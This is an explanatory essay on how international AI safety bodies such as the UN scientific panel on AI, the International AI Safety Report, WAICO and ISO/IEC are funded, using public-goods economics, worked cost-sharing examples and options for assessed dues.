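# Funding international AI safety bodies whose benefits go to everyone

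## The bodies, their costs and who pays for them now

A few international bodies produce scientific assessments, testing methods and technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) that any country can use, whether or not it helped to pay. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, has the widest audience and serves all 193 UN member states. On the last page of the UN Panel's first report (2026), the secretariat thanked the donors "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation started by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

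Three governments and a foundation pay the visible costs of work that 193 governments may read. Other bodies in the field depend on similarly few funders, and people who work on AI governance disagree about whether that is a weakness and who should pay instead.

### Public goods and the kinds of money

Economists call something like the Panel's report a *public good* because one party can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily exclude those who didn't pay. *Free riding* means using a good that others paid for while contributing nothing, or less than the good is worth to the user. A government is free riding if it bases its AI policy on the report and could afford to contribute, but leaves Germany, Japan and Spain to pay.

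*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) sorts the income of international organizations into mandatory assessments, voluntary contributions and money that an organization earns for itself. Mandatory assessments, or *assessed contributions*, are membership dues that states must pay and that are set by a formula. The International Maritime Organization, for example, calculates each member's share from the tonnage of its merchant fleet. A *voluntary contribution* is money that a government, foundation or company chooses to give and may stop giving. The gifts to the UN Panel are voluntary, as was 95 percent of the International Organization for Migration's 2024 budget.

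*Earmarked funding* is a voluntary contribution that the donor restricts to a stated purpose, project or place, such as a gift that the World Health Organization may spend only on vaccines. *Core funding* is money that a body may spend on any part of its mandate, so its secretariat can move funds from travel to translation without asking a donor. Assessed dues are usually core funding, while voluntary gifts may be core or earmarked. Donors can also give *in kind*, by lending staff or providing a meeting hall instead of sending money.

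### What each body produces

The UN Panel's main product is one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter thematic briefs when the members think them necessary. In the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states limited the work to civilian AI and asked for findings that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, it sets no rules and enforces no standards, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. The first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026. It is free to download from its web page, with the executive summary in all six official UN languages. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May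 2027.

That meeting is the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum the Assembly created in the same resolution. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups meet for up to two days to discuss how to govern AI. The Panel presents its report there, and the two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. The Assembly kept costs down by holding the Dialogue alongside UN conferences that would happen anyway, in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027.

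The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is older and narrower than the UN Panel. It is a scientific review of what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. The UK government commissioned it. Its chair is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel. Other countries take part through an expert advisory panel. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*, a UK government list that uses the Report's earlier name, includes entries for France, Germany, India, Indonesia and Japan. India's entry is Balaraman Ravindran, who now also sits on the UN Panel. The two assessments therefore share some of their people, but they have different funders.

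National institutes such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test AI models, which neither of these bodies does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links these institutes, and its members compare methods for measuring and testing the most capable models. The Network is among the most tangible results of the series of international AI summits, according to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) by Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Finlay wants governments to connect the Network's work with the UN Panel's.

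The Network consists of national institutes, but a single government funds each institute, sets its tasks and can keep its results private. But when UK AISI publishes a test of a model used in dozens of countries, officials in all of them can read the result. The UN Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. British taxpayers thus finance a public good for people in other countries, and the expense does not appear in any international body's accounts.

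The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai, and reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of countries, writes in her Kommersant column *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority") that by 12 August the Chinese foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states. None of these states belongs to the G7 or the European Union. China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* ("Russia became a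 co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization"), on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, at least for Russia.

WAICO's planned output is less settled. Sytnik lists coordinating technical standards, training specialists, running joint projects, and matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it. Non-members could also use an agreed standard, but training places and shares in joint projects go to those who take part, so much of the planned output would be a benefit of membership and only loosely a public good. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics at the members' first summit, in Beijing.

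The last two bodies are old standards organizations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are associations with national members, and they write AI standards through a joint committee. The best-known of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organization should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. Companies and regulators anywhere can adopt such a standard, and one firm's use of it doesn't limit another's. But they generally have to buy the text, so ISO and IEC can exclude people who don't pay, at least from the document. The standards therefore meet only one of the two conditions in the strict definition of a public good. Sales also give the two organizations an income that the UN Panel doesn't have.

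### Who pays

The table sets out the position of each body. Where a national budget stands in for an international one, the cell makes that clear.

| Body | Output | Legal basis | Who pays | Type of money | Latest known amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Annual scientific assessment; thematic briefs | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Germany, Japan, Spain, Omidyar Network Fund; UN bodies lend staff | Voluntary, in cash and in kind; existing UN resources | Not published |
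| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yearly meeting; co-chairs' summary | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | The UN; any donor that volunteers | Existing UN resources; voluntary | None known |
| The Report | Scientific review of AI capabilities and risks | Commission from the UK government; no treaty | UK government | Voluntary, from one government | None known |
| The Network | Shared methods for measuring and testing models | Cooperation among national institutes; no treaty | Each member's own government | National budgets | No common budget known. National institutes in 2024: UK £100M, US $10M |
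| WAICO | Standards coordination, training, joint projects (planned) | Founding agreement of July 2026 | Member states; with the council's approval also companies, individuals and others | Annual dues; voluntary; project income | None known |
| ISO and IEC | Technical standards | Associations under Swiss law | National members; buyers of standards | Membership fees; sales and royalties | Royalties: nearly a third of ISO's 2023 revenue |

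More parties pay for the UN Panel than the four on its donor list. In the founding resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", and it encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to give money voluntarily. Existing UN budgets therefore cover part of the cost. At a press conference in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO would supply members of the secretariat. The Panel's report names 21 people in all. Nine are rapporteurs from five UN bodies, three come from the United Nations University and help with drafting, and two work on fundraising and logistics. To the extent that member states' dues pay these salaries, the 190 governments not on the donor list also contribute to the Panel, though they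 never decided how much.

The amounts the four named donors gave are unknown. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the acknowledgement doesn't state the amounts, the conditions, or how much was money and how much was help in kind. The General Assembly had asked for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that request. For example, Spain is a donor and the Panel held its one in-person working retreat in Madrid in April 2026, but an outsider can't tell whether Spain lent a building, sent cash or did both.

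Voluntary contributions are needed for meetings like the Madrid retreat. Staff on loan can organize a video call, but bringing 40 people from 33 countries into one room takes new money. According to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the retreat had set the structure and scope of the report and that more such meetings would be vital, and he asked member states to keep funding them.

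The information on the Report is thinner still. Finlay calls it UK-funded, and the countries with experts on its advisory panel don't necessarily pay anything. For the Network there may be no common purse worth the name. Curl describes the institutes' cooperation as a loose arrangement in which each government decides alone what its institute should do and how much to spend on it, and the 2024 figures show how far apart those decisions can be. The United Kingdom gave its institute £100 million, or about $132 million, for work that ran from standards to research grants. The United States gave its own $10 million and had it concentrate on evaluating models. (Both institutes have changed their names since, and the budgets may have moved too.)

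WAICO is the only body created specifically for AI whose members will owe annual dues. Sytnik, who read the agreement text published by the Russian foreign ministry, says it also allows income from joint projects and, if the council approves, voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals. Each member has one vote in the council regardless of how much it pays. The agreement does not cap the share of funding that a single donor may provide or require a public register of receipts. The UN Panel has stricter written rules on disclosing receipts, but its practice so far has been only slightly stricter.

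The table suggests a rough pattern. The Panel and the Report give their findings away and depend on gifts from a few governments and one foundation. WAICO and ISO can keep at least some of their benefits for those who pay, and they have dues or sales to draw on. Six bodies are too few to prove much, and the UN is a counterexample, since it collects dues from every member for much work that benefits everyone. But the pattern is what we would expect if governments pay more readily for benefits they would not get otherwise.

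### What such bodies cost

With so few published amounts, the best guide to the scale of the costs is Curl's review of the budgets of 20 existing international organizations. He groups them by function and derives from each group a yearly range for an AI body that would do the same kind of work:

- scientific consensus-building, about $5 million to $50 million
- political coordination, about $50 million to $500 million
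- enforcement of standards, also about $50 million to $500 million
- management of systemic risks and response to crises, $100 million to $1 billion
- joint research, $1 billion to $10 billion
- sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries, $1 billion to $10 billion

The highest cost on this scale is about two thousand times the lowest because different kinds of work need different resources. Consensus-building mostly needs experts' time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model for most proposals of this type, runs on about $10 million a year because its scientists volunteer. Curl doubts that an AI body could do the same. The IPCC reports every five to seven years, and climate experts already find the workload unsustainable. AI changes faster, so an AI panel would have to report more often and would probably have to pay its authors. The UN Panel's first months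 support his point about workload. Bengio told the General Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week, and the founding resolution does not provide for paying them.

Coordination and enforcement cost more because they need a permanent staff to deal with many governments or inspect many sites. The usual comparison for enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what states do with nuclear material. For research, the main expense is equipment rather than staff. States spend about $3 billion a year on the International Space Station. An AI laboratory would need computing power, and a public one would have to bid for it against companies with far more money. The cost depends heavily on how ambitious the laboratory is. Curl notes that a body which only studied the risks of AI could test and adjust existing models and would never need to train a large one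 from scratch. He also mentions an American plan for shared research computing that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or roughly $430 million a year, which is well below the low end of his own range for joint research.

These figures are estimates based on comparisons with existing bodies, not budgets, and Curl calls the comparisons imperfect. None of the ranges is based on the accounts of an international AI body, since hardly any existed when he wrote in October 2024. The UN Panel could provide the first real test of the lowest range, but it hasn't released its figures. Some of the bodies in the table also fit his categories badly. The Global Dialogue's function is political coordination, but it is a two-day meeting attached to another conference and surely costs far less than $50 million. WAICO's costs could fall in almost any of the ranges, depending on whether its joint projects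 are seminars or data centres.

The estimates still show the rough scale of the costs. If all 193 UN members split the cost of a scientific panel equally, each would owe between about $26,000 and $260,000 a year across Curl's range. That would be a noticeable expense for some small states but not for any large economy. UK AISI's 2024 budget alone would have paid for the IPCC thirteen times over. Curl also warns that money isn't always what a body lacks. A bigger budget won't make experts agree if they can't predict what AI will be able to do. Nor will an offer to fund an inspectorate persuade the countries that control the supply of AI chips to share control with it if they don't want to.

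## Why shared safety work is hard to fund

A scientific panel on AI would cost any large economy very little, yet the UN Panel's donor list includes only three governments. To explain this, economists point to the gap between what a shared good is worth to everyone together and what it is worth to the government deciding whether to pay.

### How much to provide, and who provides it

Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should provide, in a paper that, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, notes, ran to just two and a half pages. With a private good such as bread, each extra loaf goes to one buyer and is worth baking if that buyer values it at more than it costs. An extra unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so their benefits add up. Samuelson's condition is to keep providing the good until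 the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what each would gain from one more unit) equals the marginal cost (what that unit costs to produce):

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Some goods can only be provided in full or not at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, providing such a good can leave everyone better off if the most each user would pay adds up to more than the good costs.

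A self-interested government follows neither rule. It counts only its own benefit and stops buying when the next unit costs more than that government would gain from it. The combined benefit to all users may still be far greater than the cost of that unit, so there is too little of the good even when somebody pays.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that in a very large group, each member's share of the benefit from a shared good is usually too small to give anyone a reason to pay for it. That is why states collect taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make paying worthwhile. Few UN members have both a large stake in advanced AI and the means to assess it, so the relevant group for funding may be small.

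Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to organizations whose members are states. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are identical except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and income. Suppose they start by paying in proportion, so that Big Atlantis provides two thirds of the defence and both get the same total protection. One more unit of defence costs either country the same, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people there. Big Atlantis will therefore want to buy more, or Little Atlantis will cut back, and Big Atlantis ends up paying more than two thirds of the total. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores how defence spending reduces other spending, Big Atlantis pays for everything. Threatening to stop doesn't help it much, because it would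 lose more than its ally if it carried out the threat, and success would win only the modest sum that a small ally can add.

They tested the model on 14 NATO members, using figures from the mid-1960s. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defence, with a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share. Across 97 UN members in 1961, larger economies also tended to pay their assessed quotas more fully (correlation 0.40), even though a member that fell short could lose prestige and membership rights.

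Olson and Zeckhauser's most useful result for AI bodies concerns NATO's shared depots and pipelines. Members paid for these by agreed percentages, so each bore only a fraction of the cost of any addition. Here the pattern reversed, and larger economies spent a smaller share of their income than small ones did (−0.54). The cost-sharing rule may not fully explain this, since the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries. Still, they concluded that changing such rules would achieve more than appeals to fairness, which would leave small members with the same interest in paying little.

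Individuals, at least, free ride less than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, each participant privately decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among everyone. A purely self-interested participant would give nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions usually reach 40 to 60 percent of the level that would be best for the group. They decline when the game is repeated and rise when people can talk face to face. Most participants in these experiments are students, and officials who answer to a finance ministry may well give less.

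### A worked example

To see how these incentives would work for AI, suppose a shared suite of safety evaluations costs $30 million a year to run and any country can use it. It is worth $40 million a year to state A, $20 million to B, $15 million to C and $1 million to each of 20 small states. The total value is $95 million a year, more than three times the cost, so the suite is worth having.

State A comes out $10 million ahead even if it pays the whole bill, so it will pay alone if it must. The other states know this and pay nothing. A then pays the full cost for 42 percent of the benefit. Every state is still better off than without the suite, and A may not mind much.

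Improvements are harder to fund. Suppose a further $10 million would extend the suite to more languages, and that the extension is worth $8 million to A, $4 million to B, $3 million to C and $200,000 to each small state. The total benefit would be $19 million, but no state would pay for it alone. If the states had agreed to split the cost of additions in proportion to their benefits, A would pay about $4.2 million for something worth $8 million to it, so it would vote for the extension, as would every other state.

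Now suppose the suite's value to A falls to $25 million, perhaps because A has built a private one. The total benefit is still $80 million, but no state gains enough to pay $30 million by itself, so funding the suite now requires an agreement among several governments.

If A leaves, B and C can still keep the suite open. B might pay $17 million and C $13 million, which would leave B $3 million better off and C $2 million better off. Neither would gain by backing out, because the suite would then close. Economists call this an *equilibrium*, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Other splits would also work, as long as B pays between $15 million and $20 million and C pays the rest.

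But it is also an equilibrium for both states to pay nothing. If C won't pay, B would have to spend $30 million to get $20 million of benefit, and C would lose even more by paying alone. Both states prefer the first outcome but could easily end up paying nothing. Each needs assurance that the other will pay, for example through pledges that take effect only once they total $30 million.

The small states could help by giving $500,000 each, or $10 million in all. That arrangement lasts only if each state believes the suite would end without its payment. If the suite would plainly continue with $29.5 million, each state has a reason not to pay.

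The example also assumes that everyone knows the figures. In practice, B has a reason to say that the suite is worth only $12 million to it, so that C pays more, and nobody can check. The suite's cost may also be unclear. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations in which cooperative investment collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, although they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Mengesha attributes the collapse to doubt about what the others would do. A budget is a different kind of threshold, but B and C would have the same doubt if they couldn't tell whether the suite needed $25 million or $35 million. Possible donors to the UN Panel are in a similar position, since it hasn't published its costs.

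### Which goods need shared money

One payer can supply the evaluation suite for everybody, but many public goods can't be supplied that way. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods into five kinds by whose effort determines the supply. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, reproduced his classification, and the table gives the parts that matter for funding.

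| Kind | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is cost sharing needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Yes, when countries provide the good collectively |
| Weakest link | The weakest country's effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | In some cases |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with industrialized countries helping developing ones |
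| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, test bans | No |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time and for oil tankers | No |

A scientific assessment of AI is mainly a "single best effort" good, because one good report can serve every government and a second of the same quality adds little. The UK government could therefore commission the Report without waiting for anyone else. But governments may distrust findings that a rival paid for, and a panel with members from many countries may persuade more of them. Countries that produce the assessment together must decide how to split the bill. Goods of this kind can also be underfunded when several countries could afford them. Anomaly (2009), in his review *Why Cooperate?*, notes that leaders would rather leave the cost to another country that is able to pay.

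Building a test suite takes a single best effort, but using it everywhere is closer to a weakest-link problem, since a dangerous model can do harm far from the country that failed to test it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, reaches the same conclusion about basic safety capabilities. It calls for these capabilities, along with monitoring systems, in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI. Money for building the tests would go to the strongest laboratory, but money for using them would have to reach the countries with the least capacity.

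Technical standards usually belong under coordination. When enough developers report test results in the same format, the rest gain by adopting it too, so nobody has to pay them to do so. ISO and IEC cover the cost of drafting with fees and sales. Blomquist and colleagues instead place the development of safety assessment standards under aggregate effort, because they fear that developers will move to places with lighter rules. Either classification can be right, depending on the standard. A common reporting format is easy to follow, but a standard that makes a developer delay a profitable release gives it a reason to cheat or relocate, which brings the standard close to mutual restraint.

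Incident reporting is mostly an aggregate effort, since each report adds to what everyone knows about how AI systems fail. It also needs some coordination. Mengesha notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during a crisis. The burden of preparing for incidents falls on those who must slow development or keep spare capacity on standby, while the benefits spread widely. Poorer countries would probably need help to set up reporting offices.

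None of these four outputs depends mainly on mutual restraint. AI Impacts used that category for a future in which governments lead the development of superhuman AI and each must refrain from seizing its benefits. Restraint costs an international body nothing, but verifying it requires paid inspectors.

If this sorting is right, shared funding matters most for jointly produced assessments, testing in countries that lack the capacity, and incident reporting. Most standards would not need it.

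### What a payer gets for itself

Portugal spent heavily on defence in the 1960s partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The troops it raised for that war could also add to NATO's total strength. Economists call the results of such spending *joint products*, because one activity yields both a public good and private gains that only the payer enjoys. In a qualification to their model, Olson and Zeckhauser noted that when these private gains are larger, each member spends more and the burden is less lopsided. By the time Sandler (1993) surveyed the field in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*, the joint product model was established as a separate model alongside the pure public good model.

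A government that pays for AI testing can expect several private gains. It gets staff who understand advanced models and can advise its ministers. It may get access to models before their release, which developers don't offer to every country. It also gains prestige, which is useful if it wants other countries to follow its lead. Some mix of these gains probably explains the United Kingdom's spending on UK AISI.

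Private gains can get the evaluation suite in the example funded. When the suite's value to state A fell to $25 million, no state would pay the $30 million cost alone. If running the suite also gives A expertise worth $7 million, A's total gain is $32 million, so it will again pay the full cost. The other states still get the results for free, but not A's trained staff.

An organization can also create such gains on purpose. Britain often financed its lighthouses by charging ship owners at the ports, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Ports could refuse a berth to ships that didn't pay, even though nobody could stop those ships from seeing the light. Olson thought that large organizations with voluntary membership must similarly offer a benefit that only members receive. WAICO's planned training places would be such a benefit.

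Rivalry can be useful when each party gains privately from what it funds. Olson and Zeckhauser reached a conclusion they called paradoxical, that an alliance may lose little when its members grow suspicious of one another, because each then keeps larger forces for its own reasons. Similarly, governments that distrust each other's tests of AI models may each pay for their own testing institute. This would increase the total amount of testing, though some of it would duplicate work done elsewhere.

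Governments tend to fund shared work when they also gain from it themselves. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that countries often concentrated their foreign aid on past or present colonies, although donors said they cared about poor countries in general. Similarly, a safety institute funded by one government will probably test first for the dangers that worry that government. It has little reason to check how a model behaves in a language that few of that country's citizens speak.

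### Is AI safety a public good at all?

All of this assumes that AI safety work benefits everyone, and Blomquist and colleagues argue that it largely does. A company bears the full cost of making its model safer but captures only some of the benefit, so markets provide too little safety. Both the harm from unsafe AI and the protection from safety work cross borders. Knowledge also tends to spread. A company may keep a new interpretability method (a way of working out what happens inside a model) to itself for a while, but the method eventually influences practice across the field, which has usually published openly.

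They distinguish safe and controllable AI, which is a public good, from the tools that help produce it, many of which are not public goods. A specialist who works for one institute can't spend the same hours at another, and the owner of a computing cluster can stop others from using it. They also warn that if everyone shares responsibility for safety, the few developers and states with real power over it may feel less responsible.

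The hardest problem the paper raises is that safety work and capability work are entangled. Better interpretability, for example, may help overseers and also help developers build more powerful systems. The paper lists work that can be separated from capabilities, such as incident response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and protocols for testing safety properties. It also lists work that can't, including technical alignment research (making a system pursue the goals its designers intend) and reliability improvements. Evaluation appears on both lists because some tests depend on sophisticated AI reasoning, so a shared evaluation suite could belong on either list.

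A state deciding whether to fund shared safety work must subtract any loss from helping a rival from the work's value. If state A thinks that the suite's methods would give a competitor an advantage that costs A $12 million, the suite's value to A drops from $40 million to $28 million, and A no longer pays for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing principles and methods while protecting sensitive details. Either approach would reduce A's loss but give other countries only part of the good.

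Some states may not want the good at all. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a global public good to matters on which people disagree, such as a ban on cloning for medical purposes. He thinks the framework is appealing because it covers outcomes that everyone can recognize as beneficial. Preventing an AI catastrophe is surely such an outcome, but a demanding safety standard may not be. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that developing countries could see such requirements as barriers to their growth, so the benefit to those countries in Samuelson's sum could be negative.

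A more basic objection is that the most valuable products of AI testing are easy to withhold. UK AISI can keep its results private, and a developer decides who may examine an unreleased model. A *club good* is one that many people can use at once but from which the owner can exclude people, like a film in a cinema. Blomquist and colleagues concede that countries may want to keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether anyone can exclude others from a good depends on law and technology and can change over time. An evaluation result is a club good until its owner publishes it, which makes it a public good.

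I find this objection convincing for information and access, and much less so for the safety that results from them.

If a confidential test leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, users in every country get the safer model, including those whose governments paid nothing and never saw the report.

Funding is easier when states that don't pay can be excluded. With A gone, a club that let only paying members use the suite could raise $30 million by charging B $14 million, C $10 million and each small state $300,000, and every member would be better off. But a small state that couldn't raise its fee would lose $1 million of benefit, even though excluding it would save the others nothing.

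The threat of exclusion is also more credible for some results than for others. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that allies can rarely abandon a country that shares their enemy without hurting themselves, because its defeat would strengthen that enemy. Suppose a club discovers that a widely used model can help attackers disable power grids. If failures abroad could spread to its members, the club would have to warn countries that hadn't paid, and those countries would know they could get the warning without paying. The club could more credibly threaten to withhold detailed comparisons that help a government decide which model to buy.

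## The view that every state should pay assessed dues

Supporters of assessed dues want every state to owe a shared AI body something each year. Making payment a duty of membership is an older remedy for free riding than shutting out countries that don't pay, and it means no state has to guess whether the others will contribute.

Supporters' main reason is independence. A body that assesses or tests AI will sooner or later publish something that a powerful member dislikes. Curl expects that any decision that seems to shift the balance of power between the United States and China will upset one of them. If the offended government's contributions are voluntary, it can stop paying. He points to the World Health Organization (WHO), which gets more than 75 percent of its annual budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic a global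 health emergency because it feared losing China's money. That suspicion may be wrong, but the case for dues rests only on the weaker claim that staff shouldn't have to wonder whether a candid finding will reduce their funding.

The other reason is fairness. If a safety assessment benefits every country, every country that can afford to should help pay for it.

### Curl's five principles

From this case, Curl draws five principles for funding an international AI organization. He wants dues to fund the most important work, but not to be the only source of income.

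Curl would start by tying each member's dues to what it gains. Members dislike recurring expenses they don't directly control, so the organization has to show them its value, and a formula based on benefit helps it do that. Besides the International Maritime Organization's tonnage rule, he cites the World Trade Organization, which charges by each member's share of international trade. For a joint research body, he suggests counting each country's researchers or their papers. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Italians make up 16.1 percent of the personnel and Germans 9.3 percent, so under such a rule Italy would pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy. Because members might try to manipulate the count, Curl would also cap any one member's dues and require hiring on merit. He also suggests separating dues from votes, as CERN does by giving each member one vote whatever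 it pays.

His second principle combines flexibility with penalties. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying CERN and keeping its own research institutes open. CERN temporarily suspended Greece's fees and let it remain a member. But members that neither pay nor negotiate should lose something. The UN suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) withholds technical assistance from members that don't pay. Curl lists things an AI body could suspend, including scientific reports, political meetings, model evaluations, emergency assistance and computing power. Some of these would make poor penalties, because a panel can't withhold a report that is free on its website, and refusing emergency help to one member could endanger its neighbours. Suspending votes or computing time would work better, because only the member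 in arrears would lose out.

Under the third principle, an organization should be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions stopped. Curl allows gifts for peripheral tasks such as one-off reports, where an unhappy donor can't threaten the organization's existence. The UN Panel would probably fail this test, since its core work is its report and the in-person meetings used to prepare it depend on gifts.

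Curl's fourth principle calls for formal rules on earmarked gifts. Staff who depend on such gifts spend time courting donors and reporting to them. Donors can also use conditions to get around decisions that members are supposed to make together, for example by barring the use of their money in countries under their sanctions. Curl borrows three rules proposed by Kristina Daugirdas. Each project should have a minimum number of donors, no donor should provide more than a set percentage of a programme's budget, and the organization should decide in advance which restrictions it will accept. It might accept a gift limited to vaccines but refuse one limited to coronavirus vaccines made in the donor's country. An AI body could similarly accept a gift for testing models in African languages and refuse one for testing only the models of the donor's rival.

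Finally, the organization should earn part of its income. The ITU covered 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget from sources such as publication sales and fees for radio frequency filings. Curl suggests that an AI body that enforces standards could charge companies audit fees. A scientific panel has less to sell, since charging for its findings would exclude some of the countries that need them most.

### How the UN divides its bill

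The UN uses a different idea of fairness, that states should pay broadly according to their capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) gives the percentage of the regular budget that each member must pay for 2025 to 2027.

The UN starts with each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years so that one good or bad year doesn't distort the result. It usually converts the figures at market exchange rates, then makes an allowance for debt. Countries whose income per head is below the world average get a further reduction, equal to 80 percent of the gap. If a country's income per head is half the average, for instance, the gap is 50 percent, so the UN disregards 40 percent of its income. Richer members make up the difference. This helps explain why India pays a smaller share than Canada, 1.106 percent compared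 with 2.543 percent, although India has the larger economy.

Fixed limits then apply, so no member pays less than 0.001 percent or more than 22 percent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent. The United States is at the upper limit, and 28 members are at the lower one.

The Assembly revises the scale every three years, and the shares can move a lot. The Japan Times (2024) reported that in the latest revision China's share rose by 4.75 points to 20.004 percent, while Japan's fell by about one point to 6.930 percent. The Assembly still adopted the scale by 157 votes to 5, with two abstentions. An AI body that reused the scale would avoid negotiating a new formula among almost 200 governments.

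Organizations outside the UN budget already charge assessed dues. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) bases its members' dues on the UN scale and keeps the 22 percent ceiling. The United States has not joined the convention, so the members cover its share. Algeria, for example, pays 0.113 percent of the convention's dues, about 30 percent more than its 0.087 percent share at the UN. Members of an AI body would face a similar increase if the United States stayed out.

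### Splitting a $50 million budget

Suppose an AI body costs $50 million a year, which is the top of Curl's range for a scientific panel and the bottom of his range for a body that enforces standards. Under the UN scale, the United States would pay $11 million, China $10 million, Japan $3.5 million and Germany $2.8 million. Kenya would pay $18,500, and each of the 28 members at the lower limit would pay $500, far less than under an equal split.

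Curl's first principle suggests looking for an AI equivalent of ship tonnage. One candidate is computing power, or *compute*, the total capacity of the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 large systems and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their total performance in March 2025 and China 15 percent. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though they thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, draws on customs records for a newer estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

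The table also includes the United Nations' 2025 peacekeeping rates, under which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay about 19 percent more than their regular share.

| Way of dividing $50M | United States | China | All other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular scale | $11.0M | $10.0M | $29.0M |
| UN peacekeeping rates, 2025 | $13.1M | $11.9M | $25.0M |
| Compute by location, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | $37.5M | $7.5M | $5.0M |
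| Compute delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI) | $36.0M | $5.0M | $9.0M |
| Compute delivered since 2022, with a 22% ceiling | $11.0M | $11.0M | $28.0M |

The UN scale favours countries that have a lot of AI relative to the size of their economies, above all the United States. China would have the strongest complaint, since its share of the bill would be about twice its share of compute. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom might also object, because they would together pay $8.3 million even though Pilz and colleagues describe all three as marginal in AI supercomputing. Poor countries would have little reason to resist, because the formula already protects them.

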